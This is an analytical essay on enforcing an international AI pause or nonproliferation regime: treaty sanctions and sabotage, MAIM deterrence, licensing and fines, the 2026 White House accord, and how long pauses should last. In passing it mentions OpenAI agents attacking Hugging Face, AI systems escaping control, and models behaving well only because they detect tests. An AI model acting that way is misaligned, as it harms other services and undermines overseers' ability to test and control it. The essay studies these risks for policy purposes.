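Under the draft treaty, the Executive Council decides whether a country has broken the rules. It can then order extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the treaty calls Protective Actions. But the United States and China could apparently each block a ruling against themselves, just as they could block a challenge inspection, so these formal penalties would mostly work against other countries.

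The draft partly gets around this by letting any member take Protective Actions on its own if it has credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the member would first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China also have vetoes. If these failed, it could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres. It would have to announce its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government.

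Members would also agree in advance not to retaliate against a measured attack of this kind. It is hard to imagine a nuclear-armed state keeping that promise after another country bombed its territory. Scher and colleagues reply that countries will protect themselves whatever a treaty says, and that spelling out the consequences makes the deterrent clearer and misuse less likely.

Scher and colleagues cite several precedents from nuclear weapons control as evidence that governments are willing to use sanctions, sabotage and military strikes. In 1998, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and the United States and Israel later reportedly used a computer worm called Stuxnet to destroy many of Iran's centrifuges. Iran accepted strict limits in 2015. The United States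 and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Scher and colleagues do not claim that such measures always work, and sanctions have not made North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

Sanctions would probably be too slow to stop an open violation of a pause. Suppose a country expels the inspectors and seizes a million declared H100s for a forbidden project. If going well beyond the frontier takes 300,000 chips for a year, as assumed earlier, the project would take less than four months. Refusing to sell the country new chips would limit its next project but wouldn't stop it from using the chips it already had.

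Scher and colleagues considered having governments dismantle existing chips and chip factories, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the hardware so that people could go on using today's AI. They suggest that American and Chinese officials could instead install switches in each other's clusters that would let either country permanently disable the other's chips. A switch would act much faster than sanctions and kill nobody, but each government would have to trust that the other would not use it in an unrelated dispute and that hackers could not gain access to it. Carlsmith mentions the cruder option of building approved data centres where the other side could easily attack them.

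Physical force is much less useful once a state has stolen or published a dangerous model. Bombing its largest data centres would limit how many copies it could run at once, but a one-terabyte model can run on only about 13 H100s, and the file can be stored anywhere. Other governments would have to rely on penalties large enough to outweigh the whole gain from the violation. They could still deter further spread, because a state that has stolen a model and kept it secret has something to lose if it publishes the weights or passes them to an armed group, and the victim of the theft can threaten sanctions if it does either.

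### Sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will threaten one another's AI projects whether or not they sign an agreement. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attack in the Cold War. In their view, a moratorium treaty without verification would be "toothless", and countries would break any treaty not backed by the threat of force.

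They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

- spying on a rival's AI developers
- covert sabotage, such as corrupting the training data so that the finished model disappoints
- open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
- missile strikes on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI

A large AI project is hard to protect from attack and sabotage. Above-ground data centres can't currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. A rival could also sabotage the site during construction or bribe someone who worked there.

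In theory, sabotage is a strong response because it removes the gain from cheating, whereas sanctions only add a penalty. Covert sabotage is a poor deterrent, however. Training runs sometimes fail without interference, which helps the saboteur avoid detection, but a government that blames the failure on bad luck will try again.

Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. An AI project becomes threatening gradually, so a government could attack too early or wait too long. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says that successful deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond, and concludes that the scheme does not yet meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

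*Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that MAIM can deter the main decision-makers only if they already believe in it. It also predicts that the standoff will be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will make dangerous projects smaller. Carlsmith says the arrangement looks "dangerously unstable" at first glance, since it depends on countries failing to develop good defences against sabotage. But he sees a serious advantage in that it could grow out of existing rivalries without anyone organising it.

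*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics by returning to the original paper's premise that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If this premise is right, governments can't avoid threats of sabotage and can only make them less dangerous. The original paper suggests agreeing on the ladder of responses, opening data centres to inspection and building them far from cities. It also says that the standoff should not last for decades.

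Deterrence risks escalation, but a race without it is also dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that sabotage raises the risk of war but argues that an uncontrolled race does too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Nobody has a reliable estimate of which risk is greater.

A pause treaty could give MAIM the clearer red lines it lacks, since training above an agreed limit or expelling inspectors is much easier to identify than a rival getting too far ahead. The treaty would in turn need a deterrent like MAIM in case a major power withdrew. Neither would do much about terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues say that deterrence restrains what states intend to do, but that rogue actors are too unpredictable to deter, so governments have to limit what those actors can do.

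### Companies and individuals

Governments have far more power over companies on their own territory than over one another. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic enforcement and points out that governments already ban some research on chemical and biological weapons. He would require AI companies to prove to a neutral body that their next step is safe, as aircraft makers and nuclear plant operators do.

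Under a licensing system, the regulator could suspend the licence of a company that broke the rules, without waiting for a criminal trial. This would suit a pause, because a large company can't easily hide its main data centres and has a lot to lose.

Fines alone may be too small to deter violations. Suppose a company has annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is 3 percent of that, or $600 million, and the chance of detection is 90 percent. If detection would stop the violation before the company gained from it, the fine would deter violations worth up to $5.4 billion. If the company could keep its gains after being caught, the fine would deter only violations worth up to $540 million. A regulator that could also confiscate chips or close the business would have a much stronger deterrent.

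The draft treaty would have each government set penalties for individual researchers that are severe enough to deter forbidden work. Scher and colleagues cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which punished unauthorised disclosure of nuclear secrets with fines and prison. They also suggest that governments could consider extending the law on crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

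Governments can also reduce the temptation to cheat. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would have less reason to sell their skills. A pause would put many AI researchers out of a job, and a similar programme might cost less than catching those who break the rules later. The draft also provides a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident, which scientists might otherwise hide for fear of prosecution.

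Open release of model weights is probably the easiest nonproliferation violation to deter, provided the developer is a company within reach of the law. A company that publishes weights to win customers does so under its own name, so it is almost certain to be caught, and a penalty somewhat larger than the commercial benefit should be enough to deter it. An anonymous employee who leaks a model on principle is much harder to deter. In either case, the authorities can order websites to take the weights down, which makes them harder for casual users to find but doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

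All these penalties are weaker across national borders. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so its prosecutors can charge people there but usually can't arrest them. The US government can also cut foreign companies off from American technology. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu AI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. Seventeen months later the company, by then called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in the British hacking tests described earlier. The listing may still have slowed the company down.

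A pause faces the same problem with foreign developers, though governments can at least try to deny them the chips they would need to pass the frontier.

### What binds anyone now

The most prominent American commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

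It describes four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for unintended hacking. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor should check them again. A committee of the board should receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

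In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks, criticises the pact's wording. The companies write that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike that language from a binding agreement because nobody could show that a company had broken it. The companies' firmest promise is that they "will meet regularly" to set standards. But they also say they are committed to the controls and that it may make sense to turn them into law over time, according to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

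Under the accord, the legal penalty L in the inequality is zero. A company that ignored the accord might lose customers or the president's goodwill, but no regulator could fine it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord also doesn't limit training or the publication of weights, so a company could follow it completely while developing AI as fast as it can.

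Penalties under American export-control law include up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations. On 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, which Amir says was the only way it could comply.

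Two weeks later the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

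The episode shows that a government can restrict a hosted model within hours. The government would have had much less power over a model people had already downloaded, and American export rules have generally exempted published information. Anthropic also noted that the weakness behind the order could be reproduced in rivals' systems, so suspending two models did not contain the capability.

Stopping a training run is legally harder. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national security, to require companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. His order did not let officials forbid a run, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Futures Project believes the government could already make American companies slow down. However, no federal statute appears to give a regulator explicit power to halt training, and a company could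 challenge an order to stop in court. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to get permission before training. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each.

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators clearer powers over releases. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mainly apply to models that companies offer in Europe, so they would do little to stop an American or Chinese company from training a model for its own use.

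China's 2023 rules on generative AI require some providers to pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public, and regulators can suspend services that break the rules. The rules don't cover research and development that a company keeps away from the Chinese public. So in all three places, officials can more easily act against a model offered to customers than against the training of its successor.

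## Whether a pause can be time-limited while nonproliferation cannot

One argument for preferring a pause to nonproliferation is that governments could stop maintaining the laws and inspections sooner. A pause is meant to give people time to learn to build advanced AI safely, and if they can finish that task, the pause could end after some years. Nonproliferation would have to continue for as long as the capability remained dangerous, perhaps forever.

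The claim that a pause can be time-limited while nonproliferation cannot is only partly right on both counts. Most proposed pauses have no end date, and nobody knows when the conditions for lifting them could be met. Some dangerous capabilities need less restriction once people have built defences against them.

### Why the length matters

In the earlier example of leaks, the risk grew with the number of holders. It also grows with time. With the same 1 percent yearly chance for each actor, and a rule that a single breach defeats, n actors over t years give:

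chance of no breach = 0.99^(n × t)

| Number of actors | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 82% | 55% |
| 10 | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 50 | 22% | Under 1% | Almost zero |

A three-year pause that binds 10 developers has a 74 percent chance of holding, while a ten-year rule that binds 50 holders of a dangerous model has less than a 1 percent chance. But a pause loses much of this advantage if it lasts much longer, because 10 actors over 15 years carry the same risk as 50 actors over three.

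This is an illustration, not a forecast, and nobody has measured the 1 percent. The formula assumes that the chance is constant and the same for every actor, and that one actor's behaviour doesn't affect another's. In practice, cheating by one country would encourage others to cheat, and cheaper training would bring in more actors each year.

The formula also assumes that every breach is fatal. If inspectors could stop four out of five breaches before they did any harm, the chance that 10 actors go 30 years without a fatal breach would rise from 5 to 55 percent. This would help a pause more than nonproliferation, because inspectors can interrupt a long training run but can't recall a published file.

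### A date, a condition or no end

The 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause, and the proposed hardwired pause would last about ten years. A fixed end date may make a pause easier to accept, because each party knows how much it is giving up. But researchers may not have solved the safety problem by then, and countries that expect the race to resume on a known date have good reason to prepare for it.

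Other proposals have no end date. The Casar–Sanders bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a global ban, propose a treaty of unlimited duration. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

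Many advocates prefer that a pause end when a condition is met rather than on a set date. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the campaign group PauseAI asks for a pause "of indeterminate length". It would last until there was a good enough consensus that developers could align AI systems however powerful they became, and until institutions existed to build them carefully and democratically. On the same page, PauseAI says development should resume once it is possible to build "provably safe AI".

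Proof is a much harder condition to meet than consensus, because experts might agree when the evidence is strong but incomplete. A proof would have to rule out that a model behaved well only because it detected the test, and researchers can't yet determine a model's goals from its weights. If governments took "provably" literally, they might never lift the pause.

Scher and colleagues would keep their treaty in force until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they say could take decades. They suggest several possible conditions for lifting it:

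- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with caution

They think that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

All members would meet every three years to review the treaty. However, the American and Chinese vetoes on the Executive Council also cover amendments, so either country could keep the pause in force after the other thought it safe to stop. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the limits. But the pause would then end when both governments agreed to end it or one of them withdrew, whether or not safety research had succeeded.

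Carlsmith doubts that governments could sustain a pause for decades and thinks they should plan from the start for how development will resume. He calls this "greenlighting". A developer that showed its next step was safe could go ahead, and the same test would apply to each more capable generation of AI.

Regulators could adjust the safety standard as they went. If secret projects were catching up, for example, holding careful developers to an extremely high standard might let a careless one build superintelligence first. Carlsmith also warns against demanding formal proof or near-total consensus, because waiting has downsides too.

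His proposal is more practical than a single long halt, but it makes a pause harder to describe as time-limited. Even if each stop is short, the authority that can order one would have to stay in place.

Greenlighting is also much easier within one country than between rivals. An American company could show its methods to an American regulator that kept them secret. An international regulator would need staff whom both the United States and China trusted not to share those methods with their home countries. Secret projects could use any leaked methods, which would shorten the time the pause could safely last. Carlsmith suggests that AI-assisted evaluation or more neutral evaluators might help, but regards the risk of leaks as a serious unsolved problem.

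### How long a pause would be worth having

How long a pause should last also depends on what people lose by waiting. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it. If the only options were to launch it now or never, launching would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97 percent.

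Waiting for safety research to reduce the risk may be better than either. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, the best length of time to wait is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if someone launched it today. The yearly death rate is m₀ without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and m₁ with it (1/1,400). Safety work reduces the risk at rate r, which equals −ln(1 − g) if the work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year. A negative answer means that launching immediately is best.

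| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait if the initial risk is 20% | Best wait if the initial risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 5% | None | 8.8 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A long wait makes sense only if the initial risk is high and safety work moves at a moderate pace. If the work is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. If it is very fast, it soon removes most of the risk, so a long wait is unnecessary.

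Many people would reject this model's conclusion. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by a fifth each year, the best time to launch is after 7.3 years, when launching would still have about a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Bostrom also tries versions in which people care more about keeping the years they already expect than about gaining centuries. These versions lengthen the wait somewhat but don't change the general pattern.

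The result depends heavily on whose lives count. Carlsmith puts the yearly death rate at about 0.75 percent, based on 60 million deaths among 8 billion people. Using that rate raises the best wait in the same example from 7.3 to almost 13 years. He also calls ignoring future people a "morally glaring omission." If the aim is for humanity to survive, the drawback of waiting is the risk of some other catastrophe, such as nuclear war, in the meantime. Carlsmith roughly estimates this risk at 0.1 percent a year, which would make the best wait about 21 years.

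Carlsmith argues for a delay of at least a few years, and potentially quite a bit longer. He expects the first years of extra safety research to achieve the most. Häggström objects to Bostrom's paper more strongly. He reads it as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says he deliberately left the interests of future generations for later work, and that the paper doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

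In his more elaborate model, the most valuable pause comes after developers have built artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks) but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then test the actual system instead of its weaker predecessors. Under many assumptions, the best pause at this stage lasts from a few months to a few years.

A pause that began only after a new system had been built would be short, but it would come when enforcement is hardest. It would need strict nonproliferation from the first day, because governments would have to guard the system's weights and control its use throughout. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier for this reason, though an earlier pause may have to last longer.

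A leading developer could also pause alone and use its lead for safety work. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months.

### What ended earlier pauses

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. They had no agreed inspections, so each side relied on its own instruments, such as seismic stations and aircraft that sampled the air for fallout. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, two days after announcing that it would. It carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, so it had clearly been preparing during the moratorium. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the first Soviet test.

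The recombinant DNA moratorium ended much more smoothly. In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists complied voluntarily, under peer pressure and without inspectors. In February 1975, scientists at a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the moratorium with guidelines, which according to Scher and colleagues still prohibited especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the researchers it funded.

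In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Officials could check compliance through the grants they controlled, but the pause didn't bind privately funded laboratories or other countries. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such research. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension while officials wrote a stricter policy.

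The biologists and funding agencies could end their pauses because they were waiting for safety rules, which people knew how to write. Alignment researchers may need a scientific breakthrough, which nobody can schedule. The pauses also gave way to longer-lasting restrictions on the most dangerous work. Nuclear testing resumed after the moratorium, but the moratorium still led to the 1963 treaty, which has no end date and bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

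A short pause can also become permanent. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Germany shut down its oldest reactors for what was supposed to be three months. They never restarted, and the country closed its last nuclear plants in 2023. Bostrom worries that something similar could happen to AI, especially under a strict global agreement that left nowhere for development to continue. Leaders might find a reason to extend the pause each time it was due to end.

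The AI companies' own pauses in 2026 were much shorter. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI spent two weeks with some of its reinforcement learning stopped (training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores). It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI announced a wider pause on work with its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

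In each case the company set its own conditions for restarting, and outsiders learned about the pause mainly from its announcements. These pauses show that developers can stop and restart parts of their training when they want to, but they offer little evidence about whether a rival would stay paused or how anyone else could check.

### What builds up during a pause

If hardware and methods keep improving while nobody can use them to train better models, AI could advance suddenly when a pause ends. Critics call this build-up a compute overhang. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who notes that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years, and better methods would add to the gain.

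Over a three-year pause, better chips would multiply what developers could do for the same money by about 2.3. If methods also improved threefold each year, the combined gain would be about 62-fold, a very large jump for regulators and safety researchers to handle at once. Without a pause, if training compute also kept growing fivefold a year, the frontier would have advanced more than 3,000-fold by the same measure. The overhang would therefore equal about 18 months of normal progress, or more if manufacturers kept adding chips that developers could switch to training.

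PauseAI replies that the pause should also cover relevant improvements in hardware and algorithms, and that nobody should lift it until developers know how to build safe AI, including with the more advanced hardware. Covering hardware and algorithms would reduce the overhang if governments could enforce it, though algorithms are much harder to control than chips. Waiting until developers know how to build safe AI works only if the pause holds that long.

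Governments could also raise the limit gradually. If they allowed a fourfold increase every six months, developers would use up the 62-fold overhang in three steps over about 18 months, with time for testing between steps. This fits well with Carlsmith's greenlighting. But inspectors would have to enforce each intermediate limit while every developer had the means to go far beyond it, so the monitoring would have to outlast the halt.

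Bostrom also raises the concern that a pause would give people less chance to learn from living with gradually improving AI. Supporters can reply that people would keep using and adapting to today's systems. This is a good answer for the risks of existing models, but experience with those models would not prepare anyone for new abilities that appeared all at once after the pause.

The overhang also gives governments a reason to keep extending the pause, since the jump in capabilities they fear when it ends gets larger each year. In Bostrom's most extreme case, the pause lasts until people can build or run superintelligence on ordinary computers, and then nobody can govern it.

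### Restricting a capability until defences are ready

Nonproliferation can also have a planned end. Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, society knows what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. Restrictions would delay the capability's spread, and their success would depend on how well people used the delay.

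A clear forecast can start the buffer before any model has the capability. If F is the warning time from the forecast, L is the usual lag before the capability spreads, and N is the extra delay from restrictions, then:

time to prepare = F + L + N

Suppose a forecast gives one year's warning, freely available models normally follow six months after the frontier, and restrictions add 18 months to that delay. Society then has three years to prepare. If hospitals need five years to replace vulnerable equipment, either the restrictions would have to add 3.5 years or the hospitals would have to move faster. An extra year of warning from better forecasting would help as much as an extra year of delay from restrictions, and it would not limit what anyone can publish.

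For cyberattacks, Toner suggests a large programme to help operators of critical infrastructure understand the coming threats and change their practices. Governments could also pay for defensive software built with the best available models, so that it is widely used before attackers have the same abilities. Governments would also need plans to keep the economy running after a major attack.

For biological attacks, she suggests:

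- screening people who order synthetic DNA and other key materials
- vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, and factories that can quickly produce more
- stockpiles of protective equipment
- better systems for spotting outbreaks early

Toner says that she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch of the effort required.

She is also far from sure that the approach will work. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, together with economic upheaval, international conflict and AI systems that escape control. In that case, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Even if the threats came one at a time, the buffer might be too short or the changes too difficult.

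Biology already looks like a hard case. Toner judged that the buffer for helping novices create known pathogens had begun. She cited the safety report on Deep Research, a research tool released in early 2025, in which OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. Open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by months. A government could buy masks in that time, but it might not get a universal flu vaccine, which scientists have been working on for decades.

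### Which dangers allow a defence

Software is the most promising case for time-limited restrictions, because developers can fix a weakness and send the repair to millions of computers. If defenders get the best models first, they can find many weaknesses before attackers do. The protection is incomplete, since people are slow to install updates, and hospitals and power stations often run old equipment that is hard to update. New software also brings new weaknesses. But restrictions on a particular model could end once defenders had dealt with most of the attacks it made possible.

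Countries can prepare some defences against known pathogens. The United States has enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, though many other countries don't. An engineered virus might get around existing vaccines, and developing a new vaccine takes time. Regulators authorised the first widely used Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Masks and clean air work against many airborne diseases, including unknown ones, but only if enough people have them in time.

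Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can solve the problem in general. They expect AI to make possible at least one catastrophically dangerous technology that is too difficult to defend against. Biological weapons are one possible example, and advanced nanotechnology and new methods of psychological manipulation are more speculative. Even where defenders eventually have the advantage, there may be a dangerous period first.

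How long a nonproliferation regime must last depends on the capability. Restrictions on a model's hacking ability might be needed for only a year or two. Restrictions on its ability to help design new pathogens might have to continue for decades, or until they failed. A model with both abilities could not be released safely until defenders were ready for the more dangerous one.

Some defences are themselves open-ended restrictions. If governments stopped limiting access to biological models because companies screened every DNA order, those companies would have to keep screening indefinitely. That would still be an improvement, since far fewer people order DNA than use AI, which makes enforcement more manageable.

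### A 25-year treaty that became permanent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 with a term of 25 years. Some countries without nuclear weapons, including Italy and West Germany, had not wanted to give up the option forever. The treaty therefore required a conference in 1995 to decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely.

In 1995, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, without a vote. Nuclear weapons were as destructive as they had been in 1970, and no country had a reliable defence against a large attack. Another fixed term would have encouraged governments to plan for the day it ran out. This supports the idea that nonproliferation tends to become permanent when there is no good defence against a danger.

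The end date still gave other members bargaining power, because the nuclear powers wanted a permanent treaty. In return, those members obtained stronger reviews every five years and a commitment to finish negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty on time, but it has not come into force.

Governments have agreed to nonproliferation measures that expire. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's centrifuges for about 10 years and its stockpile of enriched uranium for 15. Critics objected that Iran could expand its programme afterwards. Supporters valued the extra time and hoped that relations would improve. The United States left the deal in 2018, long before those limits ran out, so nobody learned whether letting them expire as planned would have worked.

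An AI agreement could let restrictions expire once defences are in place instead of on a set date. Regulators might review the restrictions on a hacking model every six months and lift them when most hospitals and utilities had installed the necessary protections. They could measure installation more easily than progress towards alignment. But a government that enjoyed controlling access to AI might keep finding the protections inadequate.

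### What follows a pause

If a pause succeeded and researchers learned how to build a superintelligence that reliably does what its operators want, someone would still have to keep it from terrorists. That is the task of nonproliferation, with much more at stake, so the conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting a halt include controls on proliferation.

Solving alignment doesn't ensure that everyone uses the solution. A company might skip a safety method to save money, and a government might remove one that limited what its military could do. If a single careless project can cause a catastrophe, the ban on unsafe development has to continue after responsible developers resume work.

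The main hope for ending both a pause and nonproliferation controls is that safe superintelligence would help people build defences. Bostrom expects it could counter new biological weapons and help countries avoid war. Carlsmith agrees that it could eventually make civilisation much more secure, but he would not be surprised if the years after its creation were still dangerous. During those years, governments would need to control both who had the new systems and who was building others.

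Much of a pause could still end. Companies could train more capable models again under supervision, and most researchers could return to work that the pause had banned. Inspectors would still need to know where the large computing clusters were, because their owners could train a system on them without the safety methods. If training had come to require much less computing power during the pause, inspectors would also have to watch clusters that had been too small to matter when the pause began.
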